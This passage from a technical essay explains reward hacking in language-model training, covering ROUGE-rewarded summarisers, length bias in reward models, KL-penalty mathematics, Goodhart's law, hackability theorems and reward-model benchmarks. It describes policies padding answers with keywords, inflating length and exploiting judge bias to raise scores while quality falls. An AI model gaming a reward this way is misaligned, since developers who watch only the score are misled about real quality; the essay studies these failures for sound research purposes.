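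A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix, shows what the raters were reacting to. The reward-only model's summary begins well, with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article, but then breaks up into fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Short, broken-off sentences towards the end were this model's most common problem. Its summary still had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the three, at 50, compared with 44 for the combined model and 42 for ordinary training. The fragments probably raised the score because they contained words likely to be in the reference.

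When Paulus and colleagues used a different version of ROUGE, ROUGE-2, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

They had expected trouble of this kind, and the combined objective was their remedy:

loss = γ · (reinforcement learning loss) + (1 − γ) · (next-word prediction loss).

They set γ to 0.9984. Because γ also has to make up for the different sizes of the two losses, next-word prediction has more influence than this value suggests. The next-word prediction term keeps the model close to how people write summaries, much like the KL penalty.

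The combined model scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 and 2.9 points higher on readability than the model trained on the reward alone. It also did better than ordinary training on every measure in the table, though by only 0.28 points on readability. So ROUGE was useful as a reward when another part of the objective kept the text fluent. The summaries could still be inaccurate. In the Button example, the combined model's summary reads more smoothly but makes the nonsensical claim that Button was somebody's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

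*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the model trained purely on the reward out of its score comparisons because of its poor readability. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) instead adds more rewards. It combines a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight with a reward for entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from another. The combination beat a plain ROUGE reward on automatic scores. Human raters also preferred its summaries to those of an earlier model by See and colleagues, for both relevance and readability, but that comparison doesn't show whether people would have preferred them to summaries from a model trained on ROUGE alone.

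### A reward for length alone

By 2023, reward models were the standard source of reward. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it could in principle learn what makes one answer better than another. Singhal and colleagues tested how much a reward model had learned beyond "longer is better". They trained one policy on a reward model's scores and another with a reward only for approaching a target length, then compared both with the starting model.

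| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length with reward model | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Average length with length-only reward | 118 tokens | 252 tokens | 98 tokens |

The win rates are nearly the same. Each comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences are too small to establish which reward was better on any of the three datasets. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the reward model wrote answers almost twice as long as the other policy's, with little gain in win rate.

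Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the rise in the reward model's scores came from longer answers. They sorted answers from before and after training into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. If training had improved the content, a 150-token answer should have scored higher after training than before. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands, so about 2 per cent of the gain was unrelated to length. The figure was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

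The 2 per cent is a rough figure because the trained WebGPT answers were so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both models. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths stayed closer together and the share rose to 15 per cent, but the total gain was much smaller. In both cases, most of the gain came with extra length, though some of that gain may have reflected better answers.

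If the models that judged the answers favoured long ones, that could also have raised both policies' win rates. The length-only policy was guided by the KL penalty as well as by length, and without the penalty it lost almost all of its gain on RLCD. The good results therefore came from training a model that could already write decent answers to write somewhat longer ones without changing its style too much. Singhal and colleagues also chose the target lengths by hand to prevent the answers from becoming too long.

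### Why the reward models relied on length

The reward models predicted people's preferences more accurately than the rule of choosing the longer answer. Their accuracy was 61.5 per cent on WebGPT, 70 per cent on Stack and 80 per cent on RLCD, which is 6, 10 and 17 points higher than the rule's. They had learned something besides length, but this did not produce better policies. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, so a policy could usually raise its reward by writing more.

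To find out how this happened, Singhal and colleagues tracked each reward model's confidence on individual training pairs. On most pairs, the model stayed nearly undecided. When it was confident, it had usually picked the longer answer, whether or not people had preferred it. The models seem to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs, and to have learned little from the rest.

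One remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until the longer answer is rejected as often as it is chosen. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary reward-model policy's answers in 57 per cent of comparisons. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, so balancing the data hadn't removed the bias.

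Singhal and colleagues had more success on RLCD when they added pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different one. This trained the reward model to favour relevant answers and reduced the correlation with length to 0.43 without lowering accuracy. But the resulting policy lost to the ordinary one in 56 per cent of comparisons. On Stack, the same change produced a policy that won 58 per cent of comparisons, with answers about as long as before.

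Another approach left the reward model alone and changed the reinforcement learning. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens, and the resulting policy won 49 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one, so the extra hundred tokens had made almost no difference to which answer was preferred. Penalising length directly was less successful, because the policy then failed to learn on WebGPT and Stack. None of these changes brought the answers back to their original length.

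These experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and reward models from 2023. Their win rates also lack a length correction like the one AlpacaEval now applies. But people still preferred longer text in later Chatbot Arena votes and in the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed in 2026. Reward models can pick up other surface features in the same way, as Puri and Prakash's seems to have done with hedging.

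## Why does a good predictor become a bad target?

Preference data cover answers that some model already writes. A score fitted to those data may rank those answers well, but training on the score changes which answers the policy writes, and the score may not rank the new ones well. For the KL-penalised objective, a short calculation gives the optimal policy and shows how strong the penalty must be to keep a flawed score useful.

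### The policy that training is heading for

For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers and the probabilities must add up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. At the maximum, every answer must satisfy

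r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials then gives the best policy, π*, which is the solution stated earlier with its constant written out:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) derives the same formula in a way that also proves it maximizes the objective, J. J equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

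*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, choosing a small β means treating the reward as strong evidence, whether or not it is reliable.

Because the score is exponentiated, a score with no upper limit can make even extremely rare answers likely. With β = 1, an answer that starts out a million times rarer than another becomes equally likely once its score is 13.8 points higher. At 0.01 points per word, as in the earlier example, 1,400 words of filler would be enough.

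### An example with four answers

Suppose that a starting model can give only four answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Detailed and correct | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.199 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Padded with keywords | 0.001 | −1 | 8 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.66 when each answer is weighted by how often the model writes it. This is almost as high as the correlation of 0.71 between Page's thirty proxes and the teachers' grades. The formula for π* gives the following policies.

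| | Concise | Detailed | Wrong | Padded | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| β = 2 | 42.3% | 41.8% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| β = 1 | 19.7% | 32.2% | 4.8% | 43.3% | 4.33 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 7.99 | −1.00 |

With the strong penalty, training mostly does what the developer wanted. The wrong answer becomes less common relative to the detailed one, and mean quality rises. The padded answer becomes 28 times as common but stays rare. As the penalty weakens, quality peaks at about 0.91 near β = 2.6. By β = 1 the padded answer is the most common of the four, and by β = 0.5 the policy writes almost nothing else. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

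The score is wrong only about the padded answer. If the starting model never wrote that answer, the same three values of β would give mean qualities of 0.95, 1.03 and 1.13, so weakening the penalty would keep raising the mean quality. The correlation held over the answers that the starting model usually gave, which carried nearly all the weight in calculating it. A developer who checked the score on 300 sampled answers would probably never see the padded one.

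Ordinary correlation is therefore the wrong statistic for judging a target. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the change in true quality at the optimum equals the covariance, under the starting model, between quality and e^(r/β)/Z. The exponential gives the highest scores much more weight. In the four-answer example, the correlation between quality and e^(r/β) is only 0.09 at β = 2 and −0.12 at β = 1.

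In principle, a developer could use this result to predict the outcome before training, using only graded samples from the starting model. However, the samples would have to include the rare answers that matter. In the example, samples without the padded answer would predict a quality of 1.03 at β = 1, when the true figure is 0.15. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β.

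Real training may stop before it reaches this optimum, because it can't reinforce an answer until the policy has written it. In groups of 64 answers, the padded answer would at first appear in about one group in sixteen. But in a typical group that contains it once, GRPO would give it an advantage of about 6.6, compared with 0.7 for a detailed answer and −0.3 for a concise one. Each such update makes the padded answer more likely to appear again. This fits the usual course of reward hacking described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in which high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down as the policy starts to produce unfamiliar kinds of answers.

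### Goodhart's law

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people rely on it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). A better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied this classification to reward models.

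The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose that a developer samples a hundred answers and keeps the one with the greatest keyword overlap. It is probably relevant, but it probably also happened to restate the question, so it is less good than its score suggests. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) · V / (V + N),

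where V is the variance of quality and N the variance of the noise. With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it does keep rising. As Gao and colleagues point out, regressional effects of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls.

In the extremal form, training pushes the policy outside the range where the relationship held. Longer answers may be better between 50 and 300 words but worse at 3,000. Gao and colleagues mention that policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. The padded answer is also an extremal case, since its score falls outside the 0.5 to 2 range of the other three.

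The causal form can appear even when a feature's value stays within the normal range. Answers with numbered steps tend to be clearly organised, but numbering muddled sentences doesn't organise them, even if the answer has no more numbers than a good one.

In the adversarial form, someone works against the measure, as Perelman and the students did when they designed the generator for the BABEL essays around e-rater's published features. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their measurements might not carry over to models that could manipulate the score.

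*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and doubts that the original law was about the regressional form. The second objection matters for training because regressional error makes the score overoptimistic, while the other forms can make training harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make this distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In their weak version of the law, pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, and in their strong version it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which is how quickly large discrepancies become rare.

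The tail of the error also determines whether a KL penalty is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the error is light-tailed, meaning that errors quickly become very rare as they get larger, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high quality. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed error.

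Padding shows how a tail can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose that once a starting model has begun to repeat a ten-word phrase, it repeats it again with probability 0.9 each time. At 0.01 points per word, each repeat adds 0.1 to the score, so under the formula it multiplies the answer's probability by 0.9 · e^(0.1/β). If β is below about 0.95, this factor is greater than 1, so each repeat makes the answer more likely and only the length limit stops the policy from repeating the phrase forever.

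Quality can also collapse when the errors have light tails. The four-answer example has only four scores, so it has no tail, but quality still collapses because the largest error falls on the worst answer.

### When can no policy exploit a proxy?

Since a proxy can fail in so many ways, it is natural to ask for one that can't fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

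J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards under the two functions. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, moving from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse. The pair is unhackable if no such policies exist.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, giving one point for each is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5) above the kitchen alone.

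The robot either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms, so it has only eight possible policies. A language model spreads probability over many answers, which makes unhackability much harder to achieve. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that at least one policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

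In the simple case of a single prompt, a policy's average reward is Σ π(y) r(y), which changes in proportion to any shift in the probabilities. Unless the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, some small shift in probability raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. If the set of allowed policies is open, a small enough shift of this kind stays within it.

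A score that ranks every individual answer correctly can therefore still rank policies incorrectly. In the four-answer example, the feature score ranks the answers correctly once the padded one is removed. But a policy that writes the detailed answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise has a mean score of 1.25 and a mean quality of 0.6, while a policy that always writes the concise answer has a lower score of 1.0 and a higher quality of 1.0.

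Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action, because both sets still contain open sets. But for a finite set of policies, their second theorem states that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

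The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They assume nothing about the training algorithm, so they are general but very conservative. A pair of rewards counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even if training would never make that change. For the three answers without the padded one, for example, the proxy is hackable, but the optimal policy improved at every value of β in the calculation. The covariance result explains this. If a score ranks every possible answer in the same order as its quality, the covariance can't be negative, so the optimum can't be worse than the starting policy.

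A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues comes closer to what worries developers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. The feature score in the four-answer example meets both conditions. Its correlation is 0.66, and the policy that maximises it has a quality of −1, compared with 0.86 for the starting policy.

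Errors in a reward can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that answers of middling quality can attract probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Some errors make the true reward rise faster than it would if the model were trained on the true reward. A proxy's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

### What happens to qualities that the score leaves out?

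Hand-crafted scores usually go wrong by omitting something that people value. None of the three features in the first worked example measured correctness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. In the model, a person values all L attributes of the world, but a machine increases a proxy based on fewer than L of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so having more of one eventually means having less of another.

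Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility falls below any given level. Utility must be continuous and increase with every attribute. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for any choice of included attributes and any algorithm the machine uses.

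Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes they reward.

A similar trade-off arises in an answer of fixed length. Suppose a share a of its words names relevant topics, the remaining share b explains them, and the answer's value is log a + log b. Optimizing a score that counts only the topics will push a towards 1. As a rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the value improves from −1.83 to −1.39. It then drops to −2.41 at 0.9 and −4.62 at 0.99, and falls without limit as a approaches 1.

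The paper's two remedies have counterparts in language-model training. One is to keep the attributes that the proxy omits from changing. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, because it discourages every kind of change. The other is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, much as developers can collect new preference pairs on the current policy's answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the machine wastes no resources, optimizing a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most will improve the outcome as long as the changes are small enough. Beyond that point, the person has to choose the proxy's attributes again.

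### Do the theorems apply to learned evaluators?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to any reward function, including a reward model or an LLM judge. They conclude that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable". Text generation fits most of their assumptions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length make the number of states finite.

The theorem assumes that the set of policies contains an open subset. There are far more possible texts than a network has parameters, so a real model can't move its probabilities in every direction, and the theorem may not strictly cover the policies it can reach. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, and unhackable proxies exist for some of these but not for others. An unhackable proxy may therefore exist for a real model, but the exception is narrow because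 one pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to make a proxy hackable.

A more serious limitation is that hackability is a yes-or-no property. A keyword count and an excellent reward model can both be hackable, so the theorem doesn't imply that replacing one with the other was pointless. In practice, the outcome depends on how large the errors are and whether the model being trained learns to exploit them.

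Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does distinguish hand-crafted features from reward models. It requires the proxy to leave out an attribute completely, as a word count leaves out truth. A reward model takes the whole answer as input and can give some weight to everything in it. In the fixed-length example, if the proxy were log a + 0.01 · log b, training would stop with about 1 per cent of the words explaining anything. The value would still be poor, at −4.63, but it would no longer fall without limit. With a weight of 0.1 the value would be −2.49, and with 0.5 it would be −1.50, close to the best possible.

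However, some qualities, such as whether a quoted source exists or a program runs, may depend on facts outside the text. An evaluator without access to those facts omits these qualities, just as a word count does. A learned evaluator may also ignore a quality it could in principle detect. Gao and colleagues liken such failures in reward models to the omissions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The theorem's prediction of unlimited loss applies less well here, since most measures of an answer's quality have a worst value.

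The same analysis applies to LLM judges. Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and define reward hacking as training that raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. The noise causes regressional error, and the policy can exploit the bias.

Training against a language model's scores can carry the same danger. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using scores from a small LLM judge that could see the correct answers. The model solved 37.5 per cent of the test problems before training. Training without a KL penalty reduced this to 1.9 per cent, while training with one raised it to 55.5 per cent.

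When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the model reached 72.9 per cent accuracy without the penalty and 72.4 per cent with it. For a model a third of the size, adding the penalty to the rule-based reward lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. The penalty kept training from failing when the policy could exploit the judge, but it mostly reduced accuracy when the check was reliable.

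## What does a fine-tuned reward model add?

A reward model computes its score in much the same way as the hand-crafted scores above, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. But its features come from a language model, and no person decides what they measure.

### How developers build a reward model

As a language model reads a text, it produces a long list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state. Its final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers make a reward model by removing this layer and adding one that outputs a single number:

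r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the language model's hidden state at the last token, computed from the whole prompt and answer. It replaces the hand-crafted features φ(x, y). The language model typically has between 350 million and 70 billion parameters.

The weights w start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. Developers then train the model on preference pairs to minimise the average of

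loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This is the same Bradley–Terry loss that fits the weights of a feature score. If the model scores the chosen answer 0.4 and the rejected one 0.9, it assigns the human choice a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If an update raises the chosen answer's score to 1.4, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

With hand-crafted features, training can change only w. Training a reward model usually changes the language model's parameters too, so the features shift towards whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

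The finished model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In an early and influential example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) rewarded each complete summary with its reward-model score minus a KL penalty. They shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

Most reward models still output a single score for each answer, which can't show that people disagree about it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, note that annotators agree with each other on only about 63 per cent of pairs in Anthropic-HH, a preference dataset. They replaced the reward model's final layer with a small network that generates a range of plausible scores for each answer.

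### Pairs that a feature list can't tell apart

Suppose a user asks, "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" The table shows four answers scored with the weights from the first worked example: 0.01 per word, 2 for keyword overlap and 0.05 per punctuation mark.

| | Answer | Feature score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At 3,000 metres, water boils at a temperature of about 90°C, so pasta will take longer to cook. | 2.38 |
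| Negated claim | At 3,000 metres, water boils at a temperature of about 90°C, so pasta won't take longer to cook. | 2.43 |
| Wrong figure | At 3,000 metres, water boils at a temperature of about 60°C, so pasta will take longer to cook. | 2.38 |
| Answer to another question | At 3,000 metres, water boils at a lower temperature, so give pasta a few more minutes to cook. | 2.38 |

All four answers have 18 words and contain all the question's keywords. The negated one scores highest because "won't" has an apostrophe. A developer could add a feature that counts negations, but whether "won't" is a mistake depends on the rest of the sentence and on how cooking works.

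A reward model can learn to separate these answers because pretraining has already taught the language model much of what distinguishes them. A model can better predict the next word after "at 3,000 metres, water boils at about" if it has learned how altitude affects boiling. Its hidden states therefore tend to differ between sentences that mean different things, even when only one word has changed. Fine-tuning has to find which of these differences correlate with people's choices, and a few tens of thousands of pairs can be enough.

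If this explanation is right, a reward model should inherit the strengths of the language model it came from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that it does. Their reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is good at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those built on Llama models ten times as large.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs much like those in the table. They asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. One edit changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", which raised the score by 0.64, equivalent to a 65 per cent chance that people prefer the new version. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model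 scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time.

However, the hidden state also carries information about length, tone and stock phrases, and the loss depends only on whether the chosen answer gets the higher score. If the better answer is also the longer one in 95 of 100 training pairs, a model that measured only length would rank those 95 correctly, and only the other five would train it to use anything else.

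Stiennon and colleagues found a likely example of such a shortcut. They added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3 per cent of the time. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice, so the question probably often belonged in good summaries in the training data. The larger model did better, at 74.5 per cent, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58.4 per cent of cases, compared with 84.6 per cent for the smaller model.

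### Learning from comparisons of summaries

The main purpose of that 2020 OpenAI project was to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They measured how often various scores agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a score couldn't do well just by distinguishing better models from worse ones.

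| Agreement with a labeler | Reddit, before reinforcement learning | Reddit, after reinforcement learning | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Larger reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Smaller reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

On the first set of summaries, the larger reward model agreed with labelers almost as often as they agreed with each other, while ROUGE did no better than picking the longer summary. On summaries produced after reinforcement learning, ROUGE did no better than chance. The reward models also agreed with labelers less often, but so did labelers with each other, so much of the drop probably came from comparing summaries that were closer in quality. The reward models were trained only on Reddit summaries, and on news articles the larger one was just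 four percentage points more accurate than picking the longer summary.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward model to those the posters had written themselves in 61 per cent of comparisons. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The larger policy trained with the reward model won about 70 per cent of comparisons, and still won about 65 per cent after controlling for length.

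Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE and the reward models as targets using best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. Optimizing for a reward model also eventually made summaries worse. When they trained policies on an earlier version of the reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, the summaries improved at first but then declined, until people tended to prefer the summaries that the model scored lower. The most heavily trained policy wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, although they still gave the gist of the post.

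### How far can training push a reward model?

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this rise and fall precisely, but asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

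They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two simple curves fitted the gold score, with the starting policy at zero:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well in tests with n up to 60,000.

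The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the gain has fallen to zero.

Larger proxies reduced over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. A better evaluator thus lets a developer train for longer and reach a higher gold score, but the score still falls after the peak.

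A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model for both. At a given distance, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

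The gold model is itself only a reward model, so the experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the source of its labels. It doesn't measure any gap between those labels and what people want. Real labelers make mistakes and disagree, while the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent.

### How accurate are reward models now?

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2022. Developers usually test them on benchmarks that measure how often a model scores the best answer highest. RewardBench, the first widely used one, consisted of pairs of answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

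Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, pairs most prompts with four answers, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 98.4 per cent on a section where the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, much like the pasta answer above, and 84.6 per cent on factual accuracy, where some wrong answers contain subtle errors inserted on purpose. It scored lowest, 66.3 per cent, on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A short program can check that instruction perfectly, and Malik and colleagues used such programs to label the answers.

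*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes another benchmark, RM-Bench, which uses deliberately inserted errors and superficial polish to test whether a reward model rewards substance over style when the two conflict. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results for the hardest comparisons, where older reward models scored between 42 and 63 per cent. A score below 50 per cent means that the model usually rewarded polish over substance. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5 per cent, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs reached 93.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that better data can greatly reduce a reward model's reliance on a shortcut, at least for the kinds of polish in the test.

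Writing with no single right answer is harder to evaluate. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to product reviews. They removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if the two texts' scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

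Ying and colleagues tested four conventional reward models, which averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy, barely above chance. They also tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One of these, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, was right on 81.8 per cent of the English pairs and 73.3 per cent of the Chinese pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model may need to reason first to judge creative quality.

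The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the other two generative models scored only 50 to 63 per cent. RM-Mistral-7B, a conventional model, scored 62.6 per cent in English, about the same as the second-best generative model. AceMath, another conventional model, was built for mathematics, so it unsurprisingly failed to recognise good poetry. Its English results are also identical to another model's in every genre, probably because of a copying error. The benchmark didn't include the newer Skywork models, which do well elsewhere.

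The pairs aren't closely matched for length either, although Ying and colleagues describe them that way. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. A few very long texts account for part of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. So the removal of length as a clue can't explain the conventional models' low scores. More likely, these models had learned from their training data mostly to recognise errors, which the benchmark had filtered out.

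High accuracy doesn't guarantee good training either. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling, benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very weak ones gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 per cent all worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones did much worse because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's.

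### Labels and upkeep

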